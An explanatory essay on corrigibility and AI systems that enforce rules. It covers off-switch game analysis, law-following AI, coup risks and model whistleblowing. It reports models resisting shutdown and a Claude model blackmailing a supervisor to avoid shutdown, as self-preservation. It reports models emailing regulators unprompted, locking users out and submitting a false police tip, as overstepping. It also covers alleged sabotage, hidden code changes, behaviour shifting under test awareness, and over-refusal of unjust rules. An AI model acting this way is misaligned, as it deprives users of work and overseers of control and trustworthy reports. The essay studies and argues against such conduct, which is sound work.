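Agreement between reviewers can also mislead. One reviewer in that study marked far fewer scenes as defective than another did when the AI's findings were hidden, but had a rate close to everyone else's when the findings were visible. The AI may have helped the reviewers see the same defects or led them into the same mistakes.

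An organisation needs cases with known answers to find out whether its review is sound. Airports add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage and record whether the screeners notice. A university could mix essays that students wrote under supervision into the flagged pile and count how many the lecturers judge to be cheating. It would also need to include some essays that the detector had wrongly cleared, because an override rate covers only flagged essays, not the cheating that the detector missed.

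## What does corrigibility require of an AI that corrects humans?

Planted test cases show whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but catching them achieves little if the AI resists correction. An AI that enforces rules may also have power over the people trying to correct it.

Soares et al. (2015) introduced the idea of corrigibility in a paper called *Corrigibility*. What counts as a correction is up to the AI's creators, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an announcement by the research institute behind the paper. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes the paper's four conditions, which could apply to exam-monitoring software like this:

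| A corrigible AI... | In exam monitoring |
|---|---|
| Tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off | It stops flagging students when the university tells it to |
| Doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers | It reports evidence in a student's favour too |
| Tends to repair broken safety measures | It reports that the override button has stopped working |
| Preserves its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes | A new version keeps the records needed to reverse old decisions |

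All four conditions are about the programmers. Software that accuses innocent students and ignores their complaints could meet them all, as long as the people who run it can change it or turn it off.

### Why would an AI let anyone stop it?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that an AI whose only goal is to finish a task has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't finish the task once it is switched off. Russell and his colleagues (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) looked for conditions under which an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

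*The Off-Switch Game* describes a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell a human what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, where switching off is worth zero. The robot wants whatever is good for the human, but doesn't know whether *U* is positive or negative. The human does know. If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is either the average value of acting, E[*U*], or zero, whichever is larger. If it waits, the human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The robot can then expect the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never worse:

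E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Waiting for the human's decision is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because that decision gives the robot information it lacks. The robot therefore benefits from a working off switch.

This result depends on several assumptions. The robot has to aim at the human's good and be uncertain what that requires. The human has to know whether the action is good and decide on that basis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Asking the human also has to have no downside.

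### A sanction as an off-switch game

The same reasoning applies to sanctions. Suppose an AI is considering whether to suspend a seller. In this example, which uses invented numbers, suspension is worth +1 if the seller is guilty and −5 if the seller is innocent, and dropping the case is worth 0. The table shows the average value of each arrangement when the probability of guilt is 80 per cent and when it is 99 per cent.

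| Who can stop the suspension | 80% likely guilty | 99% likely guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the AI acts alone | −0.20 | 0.94 |
| A perfect reviewer | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| A reviewer who approves every guilty case and half the innocent ones | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| A reviewer who is right about 90% of guilty and 90% of innocent sellers | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| A reviewer who approves 95% of cases at random | −0.19 | 0.89 |
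| A subject who always objects, if every objection stops the case | 0 | 0 |

If an AI is 80 per cent sure that a seller should be suspended, suspending the seller without review is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so an AI with no reviewer should drop the case. A perfect reviewer raises the value to 0.8. A reviewer who misses half the mistakes still raises it to 0.3, so review is worth waiting for unless the burden of each review exceeds 0.3.

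The reviewer who approves cases at random makes almost no difference, because their decisions are unrelated to guilt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly note that a robot can learn something when a human switches it off, but not when a bolt of lightning does.

When the AI is 99 per cent confident, it expects a value of 0.94 from acting alone and 0.89 from waiting for a reviewer who is right nine times out of ten. If it simply maximises expected value, it will bypass the reviewer. The off-switch argument therefore gives the AI the least reason to defer to reviewers when it is most confident, even if that confidence is mistaken.

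### What later work changed

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argued that a previous reformulation left out how the robot learns what people want, and proposed a version that includes it.

Other researchers doubt that uncertainty is enough to keep an AI corrigible. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates an objection from MIRI with a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour but certain that it should make paperclips. An enforcement AI might similarly be unsure whether a seller broke a rule, but certain that rule-breakers should be suspended. It would listen to a reviewer about the facts but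 resist a principal who wanted to abolish the rule.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) also points out that if the AI can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. For example, an AI that can read a seller's bank records may expect to learn little from a reviewer.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the AI knows things the human doesn't. In one example, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code suits. If the AI always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it runs one kind of code without asking and asks only about the kind that could crash her computer, the average payoff is 1.75. So an AI that serves her interests best will sometimes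 act without permission, even though she is perfectly rational.

The paper also proves that the human can safely make every decision if the AI can pass on everything it has observed. But allowing the AI to pass on only part of this can make it defer to the human less. This is a good reason to give reviewers the whole case file rather than a short summary.

Nayebi doesn't rely on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) proves that no single reward can guarantee corrigibility in every environment where an AI can tamper with its reward and where the reward wrongly favours some disasters. Nayebi's solution is to give the AI five separate values in strict order:

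1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

An AI built this way would wait for the reviewer even if it were 99 per cent sure that the seller was guilty, so the outcome depends heavily on the reviewer. The proof that this design benefits people assumes a vigilant overseer, who stops the AI whenever the available evidence favours stopping it. With the random reviewer and sellers who are 80 per cent likely to be guilty, even a perfectly corrigible AI would do harm on average. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an AI can accept every correction and still do more harm than good.

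Researchers have also tested whether real models accept being shut down. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

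Thorstad thinks such results are weak evidence that an AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, and points out that making AI systems easier to shut down can make them less useful. The tests also involved older models and a harmless task. Still, the results suggest that a principal should test whether an enforcement system stops when told to, rather than assume it will.

### Whose objection should stop the AI?

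In the example, a subject who always objects reduces the value of every case to zero, the same as having no enforcement. Sellers usually know better than anyone whether they are guilty, but guilty sellers have as much reason to object as innocent ones. The off-switch game assumes that the human and the robot have the same goal, but a guilty seller doesn't want what the AI is supposed to achieve.

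The evidence that comes with an objection can be much more informative than the objection itself. For instance, an innocent seller is more likely than a guilty one to have a genuine receipt. The AI should therefore treat an objection as a reason to look at the case again or send it to a reviewer, but not as an order to stop.

An AI that obeys only its principal creates the opposite problem. If the principal wants to punish critics, a perfectly obedient AI will help, and reviewers who work for the same principal may not stop it.

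The off-switch game requires less obedience than this, because the human in the game can block an action the robot proposes but can't order a different one. The argument therefore supports obeying "don't suspend her", but not necessarily "suspend her".

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) describes an AI whose goal is to keep its principal able to correct it. The AI draws pictures of cats when asked because it regards spoken orders as part of the principal's power to correct it, and disobeying even one would weaken that power. When told to kick a puppy, it asks why. That question might stop a principal who was joking or hadn't thought about it, but a cruel principal can answer it and repeat the order.

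### Do people behave worse when a machine does the work?

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes 13 experiments on dishonesty. In some, people watched a series of die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. They either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it.

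| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who used the dial never had to tell the machine to lie. A benefits agency might tell its software to recover as much money as possible, without anyone ordering it to accuse innocent people. A principal who has to write down the exact rule will find it harder to ignore what the rule does.

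In other experiments, people wrote instructions for a human or an AI to follow. There was no clear evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more than the human in the die-roll task, and they asked it to cheat only slightly more in a tax task. But human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, even though they earned more by complying. The AI models carried out about 60 per cent of these instructions in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task.

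The best remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were less effective, so a benefits agency probably couldn't rely on a vague instruction to "act fairly".

The experiments involved small sums and older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to today's systems. The finding about the dial is more likely to still hold, because it is about how people behave when they can avoid saying what they want.

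### What happens when officials can't refuse?

An official who receives an unlawful order can refuse it, and may face punishment for obeying. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues worry that "AI henchmen" could replace such officials. An AI henchman is loyal to its principal and breaks the law when doing so would help the principal and the henchman expects to get away with it.

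In one hypothetical case, a prisoner needs daily medicine to save their eyesight. After the prisoner is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If the warden were an AI, there might be nobody to sue, because American law doesn't treat an AI as a person, the medical staff didn't know the note was false, and some states have strong immunity from lawsuits.

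The stakes are much higher if a leader wants to seize power. A summary of *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need other people, such as soldiers and civil servants, to carry out their orders. *AI-enabled coups* argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take power without this cooperation. It is concerned with systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. But a would-be dictator also needs to arrest opponents, freeze their bank accounts and dismiss disloyal officials, which are all sanctions.

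Part of the protection comes from the number of people involved. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99 per cent. If 100 copies of the same AI model do the work, they may all refuse or all obey.

One refusal won't usually stop a coup, though it might delay it or make it public. Officials also influence each other, so their decisions aren't really independent. Many people obey bad orders. Robodebt, for example, kept running despite legal advice against it. Human refusal is an unreliable check on everyday injustice, but it may matter more when a leader needs many people to do something obviously illegal.

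### Should the AI put the law before its principal?

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI systems in powerful government roles should be loyal to their principals only within the law. An AI warden would carry out lawful instructions but refuse an order to withhold a prisoner's medicine. Before a government could use such a system, somebody would have to show that it reliably follows the law. Courts might also cancel official orders issued by systems that don't.

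They prefer the law to a developer's own ethical values because the law has more democratic legitimacy. If a company teaches its AI to refuse lawful requests that the company considers immoral, voters have little say in which requests those are, but they do have some influence over the law.

Laws can be unjust, and an AI that follows them strictly might enforce a cruel law more thoroughly than people would. Existing models may already lean too far towards obeying rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. O'Keefe and colleagues don't think an AI has to obey every law perfectly, and leave open which laws it should follow and how strictly.

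It is also unclear who should decide what the law means. An AI could predict how a court would rule, leaving out rulings obtained by bribing the judge or hiding evidence. But some rules that bind a government are unlikely ever to reach a court. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. Government AI systems that accepted all of these interpretations would offer little protection against a president determined to break the law.

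Letting judges control the systems creates another risk, because one ruling could immediately change how every government AI behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country hear such disputes first.

Law-following can also conflict with corrigibility. Suppose a prison service's AI refuses orders it considers unlawful, and the service retrains it to obey every order. A corrigible AI would accept the retraining. If it resisted, nobody could be sure of correcting it when its understanding of the law was wrong. The better protection is outside the AI. The law could require an independent body to approve any change to when the AI refuses, and to retest it before it returns to work.

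### Refusing an order or fighting it

An AI can refuse an order and still meet the four conditions for corrigibility if it says openly that it won't carry out the order and leaves its principal free to overrule it, switch it off or give the job to someone else. It violates those conditions if it actively resists, for example by locking the principal out, secretly sabotaging the order or disabling its own off switch.

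Sometimes refusal won't prevent harm. If the AI refuses to withhold the prisoner's medicine, the warden may get a guard to withhold it. An AI that locked the warden out of the prison's systems might save the prisoner's sight.

The argument against resistance is that the AI may misjudge the situation. If it wrongly refuses to impose a lawful suspension, a person can impose it the next day, but if it wrongly decides that its principal is a criminal and locks them out, there may be no one left who can correct the mistake. Someone could also forge evidence to turn the AI against an honest principal. Allowing an AI to resist "illegitimate" overseers also lets it decide who its overseers are.

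Refusal is therefore the better default, although it can do harm too. An AI that wrongly refuses to lock an extortionist's account leaves the victims exposed. If a government depends on one model for most of its enforcement, the company that trains the model could gain something close to a veto over the law. This is another reason to keep staff who can do the work without AI.

The AI also has to refuse openly. An AI that deliberately investigates a case badly while pretending to try may protect an innocent person, but it deceives its overseers and makes its other work harder to trust.

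### When the subject is also an overseer

Suppose an AI company uses its own model to scan staff messages for security leaks. The model flags an engineer who is about to retrain it, and the company automatically suspends her access. The model has prevented its own correction without disabling its off switch. This could happen by accident, for example because engineers who retrain models copy a lot of sensitive files.

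An AI could also do it deliberately. Thorstad describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. An AI that reads employees' messages to enforce company rules could find plenty of material for blackmail.

One safeguard is to give an AI no power over its overseers, including anyone who can change it, review its decisions, audit it or hear appeals against it. If an overseer breaks the rules, someone else should investigate, perhaps with a separate system that the overseer doesn't oversee. The safeguard should also cover indirect power. For example, if the AI's productivity scores penalise reviewers who spend longer on a case, reviewers have a reason to stop looking for its mistakes.

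Exempting overseers works for a few engineers and reviewers, but not for a whole population. Citizens help oversee the AI systems their government uses by voting, protesting and going to court, and a government can't exempt all of them from speeding fines.

Rost argues that the people an AI governs must be able to correct it or shut it down. Identifiable human institutions should have the authority to do this, and they should be able to use it with the abilities they have. A speeding fine usually doesn't affect a citizen's role in correcting the AI, but taking away someone's vote, access to a court or main means of speaking to the public may weaken it.

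*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) similarly argues that people who refuse to submit to unlawful authority need legal protection from punishment. For an enforcement system, this means a person should decide any sanction that could silence someone challenging the system. Software can silence critics even when the company later says it was a mistake, as happened when Meta suspended the No Kings account during a day of protest.

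Not every critic should be immune from sanctions. If a man campaigning against a platform's moderation also sends death threats, the platform can still stop the threats, but it should let him appeal and complain to an outside body. These channels also help the platform find its mistakes. If banned users can't complain, the bans themselves may reduce complaints and make the system seem to have improved.

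### How much do reversible sanctions help?

Reversible sanctions make mistakes less harmful. In the suspension example, suppose quick restoration and compensation reduce the harm to an innocent seller from 5 to 1. If the seller is 80 per cent likely to be guilty, acting alone is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 instead of −0.2. A perfect reviewer would still raise that to 0.8, but the AI has much less to gain by waiting for review.

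This works only if somebody actually reverses the mistakes. A marketplace could make every automated suspension expire after three days unless a person confirms it. Even if reviewers did nothing, innocent sellers would get their accounts back, but so would guilty ones.

Expiry dates also make the off switch more useful. If the marketplace discovers a fault and switches off its AI, any suspensions no one has confirmed will soon end, whereas permanent bans would continue until someone found and lifted them.

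Nayebi's fourth value, avoiding large or irreversible effects, could lead an AI to choose milder sanctions. But designers have to decide which options the AI should preserve. Nayebi's examples include keeping the off switch working and the AI's values unchanged. An enforcement AI would also need to count the effects on the people it sanctions, such as the loss of a job or a home.

Lifting a sanction doesn't always undo its effects. A court can release an opposition leader after two days in jail, but it can't restore the leader's chance to take part in an election held during those days. A would-be dictator might therefore need only a few well-timed temporary sanctions to take power.

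Davidson and colleagues recommend countering that danger by auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most advanced systems, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers. An unlawful order would then have to get past several different models. But using several suppliers helps only if at least some of their models would refuse such an order even when it came from the head of government.

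## Should an AI act against people on its own initiative?

Valve built its anti-cheat system to ban players, but a general-purpose model such as Claude or ChatGPT has no such job. People ask it to summarise files or write code, and while doing so it may come across something that looks like a crime. If it then acts against the people involved, it does so without delegated authority.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks a model to help hide money from a firm's auditors. The model could do four things:

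| Act | In the bookkeeper's case | Is it a sanction? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | It won't write the false invoices | No, it only withholds help |
| Ending the conversation | It closes the chat | Hardly, if the bookkeeper can open another |
| Reporting | It emails the auditors | Not yet, but it exposes the bookkeeper to one |
| Intervening | It locks the bookkeeper out of the accounts | A correction if it only stops the fraud, a sanction if it is a penalty |

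When a model refuses a bookkeeper's request, the bookkeeper is no worse off than if the model didn't exist, so refusing needs much less justification than the other acts. But a refusal can still hurt someone who relies on the model for their work.

When an AI reports someone to a regulator or a newspaper, it is doing something similar to flagging a concern for review. But an ordinary flag goes to a reviewer chosen by the firm the AI works for, and the firm can't take back an email the AI has sent to a regulator or a newspaper.

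Secretly doing a job badly is closer to intervening than to refusing, because it wastes the user's time and may ruin the work. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that users accused Claude of this in November. Pietro Schirano, a developer, claimed that Claude models try to "sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for machine learning research. An Anthropic spokesman replied that the company doesn't degrade such answers while the model is running, but had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. If that is right, the model gave poor answers because it lacked the skill. Users can't easily tell sabotage from a lack of skill, so companies should publish which skills they have limited.

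### Ending a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. The company meant it as a last resort for users who kept making abusive or harmful requests after several attempts to redirect them. Anthropic added the feature mainly because it was unsure whether the models had any welfare to protect. In tests, the models had shown what Anthropic called apparent distress at such requests.

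A model ending a chat is much milder than a platform closing an account, because the user can start a new chat at once or edit an earlier message and try again from there. If the company counted ended chats towards a ban, the model's decision to end one would become part of a sanction.

Anthropic told Claude not to end a chat when the user might be about to hurt themselves or someone else, which is when ending it does the most harm.

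### Claude's email to the regulators

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes a simulation in which the model managed information for an invented drug company. A simulated user asked it a simple question, and while looking through the files, the model found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial and to report three deaths as unrelated to the drug.

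Before the user could step in, the model emailed the US drug regulator and the health department's inspector general, copying in the news organisation ProPublica. It offered testimony and signed the email "AI Assistant", with "Clinical Data Analyst" on the line below. An official might not have realised that no person had checked the claims.

The model behaved like this when the wrongdoing was egregious, it had tools such as email or a command line, and its instructions encouraged initiative. In the drug company test, its instructions were to "follow your conscience" even if that conflicted with routine procedures. An operator who writes that has arguably authorised some initiative without specifying what kind. Subtler instructions led to similar but somewhat less extreme actions, and in some tests the model locked users out of systems.

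Anthropic also ran a classifier over 414 test conversations per model, looking for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for:

| Model | Conversations with such actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 58 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 42 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | 9% |

The classifier counted any drastic action, so these are not rates of whistleblowing alone. The testers also designed many of the conversations to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't show how often such actions happen in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more useful. Opus 4 overstepped more often than its predecessors, and its actions were often more extreme, but Sonnet 4, released at the same time, overstepped least often.

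Anthropic called such whistleblowing "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that it could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. In the test, for example, the model wrote to the regulator without asking anyone about the memos and deaths in the files, all of which were invented.

### What later tests found

Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has one AI system play the users and tools in invented scenarios while the model being tested responds. Anthropic tried it on 14 models from several companies. Some reported their employers even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water into the sea. This suggests that they were partly responding to details typical of whistleblower stories, such as secret memos and a nervous executive.

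*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) found that reporting rates varied widely between families of models. Telling a model to act morally raised the rate substantially. Harder tasks lowered the rate, as did more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the model more obvious things to do instead. So a company that rewrites its agents' instructions may unintentionally change how often they report people.

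Newer models have also acted without authorisation in other ways. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission in tests, though apparently not to report wrongdoing. In later case studies, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and steering a human coworker. These hidden interventions are more worrying than the email to the regulator, whose recipients could at least read what the model believed and why.

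Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its older tests, in which models resorted to blackmail. But good results are increasingly hard to interpret because models often recognise that they are being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of three tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, including one that gave the model a chance to frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku had commented so often on being tested that Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in a real case.

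The problem seems to have grown. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its tests and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of conversations, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour. A model might hold back from reporting its user because it suspects a trap, or might send a dramatic email because it thinks the scenario is a game. A low reporting rate in such tests is therefore weak evidence that the model would not act against real users.

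### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a website run by the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One of the pages contained the tip form.

An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page about the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page gave no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

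Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't forbidden it to submit forms. The company thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change that view. The tip's wording supports this explanation, since it named no suspect and reads like text made up to show how the form works.

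Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this tip with other sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites when it shouldn't have. It wasn't whistleblowing, and it is poor evidence that models are inclined to accuse people. But a detective reading a tip can't see the intention behind it. If this one had got through, the police could have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, or questioned a man who lived on that street.

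The tip never reached the investigators because it was marked as spam in the website's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police didn't explain the spam label, which may have been luck. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The delay matters for any plan to let models report people, because a company that can't quickly notice an unintended report will be too late to withdraw it before someone acts on it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

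### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It covers Anthropic's generally available models, but not every specialised one. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 lets Claude act as a "conscientious objector" by disagreeing, suggesting something else or declining to take part. If someone with the authority to do so has approved a channel for reporting a concern, Claude may also use it. But Claude should "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing", at least for now. Anthropic accepts that Claude may therefore do less than an exemplary human professional would.

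A 2025 version of the Model Spec more bluntly forbade models to adopt goals of their own, including acting as an "enforcer of laws or morality", and gave whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the reorganised version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

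| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Claude may object but must not undermine it | Models work under it, within limits that OpenAI sets |
| Drastic action | Raise concerns or decline instead | Keep to the agreed scope and limit side effects (2025 version) |
| Reporting | Only through an authorised channel | No enforcing of law or morality (2025 version) |
| Human agency | Respect people's decisions about their own lives | One of the five values |

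The two companies reach nearly the same rule for different reasons. Anthropic's rule is provisional. It thinks whistleblowing by Claude could be acceptable in principle, but that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for receiving reports from an AI. Better models would remove only the first of these reasons. OpenAI's 2025 rule was based on what models are for, so better judgement wouldn't affect it.

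OpenAI's five values leave more room for argument than a flat prohibition would. In the drug company case, minimising harm would seem to favour telling the regulator, while faithfulness to the user's intent would count against it. OpenAI makes faithfulness the foundation, so an AI following these values probably wouldn't report in most such cases.

Neither document guarantees how an AI will behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always follow the constitution, and the actions the company disclosed in October show that Claude sometimes doesn't.

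### The case for letting a model report

If the evidence in the drug company's files had been real, patients would have had heart attacks and strokes that an honest warning could have prevented. A refusal wouldn't have protected them, because the executives could have falsified the figures themselves. Most people would admire an employee who went to the regulator.

There may also be no such employee. Fraud in a large company usually needs clerks, analysts and accountants, any of whom might talk. As companies replace them with AI agents, an agent may become the only witness outside the group committing the crime. If every agent keeps quiet, automation removes one of the main ways serious fraud is discovered. This is a smaller version of the worry about dictators who no longer need officials to carry out their orders.

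Human whistleblowers often lose their jobs, and many other people stay silent for fear of losing theirs. A model has no livelihood to lose, so this threat can't silence it, though its developer can train it to stay silent.

### The case against

A model working in a company has access to only some of the company's information. A memo about hiding deaths might be a draft that the lawyers rejected, a training exercise, or part of an inquiry that the regulator already knows about. An employee can ask a colleague about the memo, but a model often has only the files it was given, and its user may be able to explain what looks like wrongdoing.

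People can also plant evidence. A competitor or a resentful employee could put a forged memo in a shared folder and wait for the company's AI to denounce the company. The forger would stay hidden, and the accusation would appear to come from inside. A forgery that worked on one copy of the model would probably work on all of them.

Even very rare mistakes would produce many false reports across millions of tasks. Suppose agents carry out 10 million office tasks a day, 100 of which involve serious fraud. If they report 90 of the frauds and wrongly report one in 10,000 of the other tasks, officials receive 90 true reports and about 1,000 false ones every day. For half the reports to be true, the agents could wrongly report no more than about one innocent task in 111,000. Nobody has shown that a model can be this accurate, and models have reported harmless acts in tests.

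Nobody is clearly ready to receive an AI's reports either. Whistleblower laws generally protect people, and a model can't be sent to prison for knowingly lying to the police, as a person can. It would often be unclear whether the accused person should complain to the developer, the company that used the model or the agency that believed it.

These arguments are stronger than the case for reporting, at least for today's models, but they mostly count against reports that nobody has authorised. A company can give its agents a channel to its compliance office and specify what evidence to attach. A report made this way is an ordinary flag under delegated authority, and a compliance officer who knows the business can quickly dismiss a misunderstanding before anyone outside hears the accusation.

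Reporting to the compliance officer doesn't help when the officer's bosses are the criminals. A legislature could require companies in certain industries, such as drug development, to let their agents send specified kinds of evidence to an outside body. The legislature could also set the standard of evidence, test the agents with planted cases and tell companies in advance what their agents will report. Regulators would still receive false reports, but they could close the channel if there were too many.

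Until something like that exists, a model that finds evidence of fraud should tell its user, refuse to help with the fraud and use any reporting channel it has been given. This will sometimes leave victims unprotected, but a user who is innocent will then know what the files contain and can go to the regulator.

Intervening is harder to defend than reporting, because the agent acts on its own suspicion before anyone else has examined it. An agent that locks a hospital's finance director out of the payment system may prevent a theft or keep staff from being paid. It can usually get most of the benefit by declining to make the suspicious payment and asking a second person to approve it.

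### When the company calls the police

A company that reads flagged chats and contacts the police is different from an AI that acts on its own initiative, even if software raised the flag. The company's staff make the decision, under a policy that the company can publish and change.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect that someone may be planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect people's privacy.

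The policy soon failed. In June 2025 OpenAI had banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in British Columbia, after its systems flagged it for violent content. Staff discussed contacting the Canadian police, the Wall Street Journal later reported, but the company decided that the chats didn't show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school.

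OpenAI then told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before it would consider a referral. It said that it would have reported the account under the new criteria, and it promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact.

Van Rootselaar's account was much harder to distinguish in June 2025 than it is now from those of users who write violent fiction or say alarming things in anger. The police already knew Van Rootselaar from earlier mental health calls, so a referral might not have prevented the attack. But it would have given them new information, which they were better placed than OpenAI to judge. A lower threshold for referral seems right when the police can combine a chat with other information, as long as they treat the chat as a reason to ask questions and not as proof.

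The opposite mistake has also happened. In 2021 a San Francisco father photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs as child sexual abuse material, and the company reported him and closed his account. American law requires companies to report apparent material of this kind to a national clearing house, so Google at least had an established channel for its report. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the police had investigated and found no crime, but that Google still refused to restore his account.

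The reviewer could see the photographs but not the nurse's message, just as a model with access to a company's files may read a memo but have no record of the meeting about it. Having a person make the referral lets the company explain the decision, learn from it and repair the damage, though it doesn't supply the missing context. In the father's case, Google could easily have repaired the damage.
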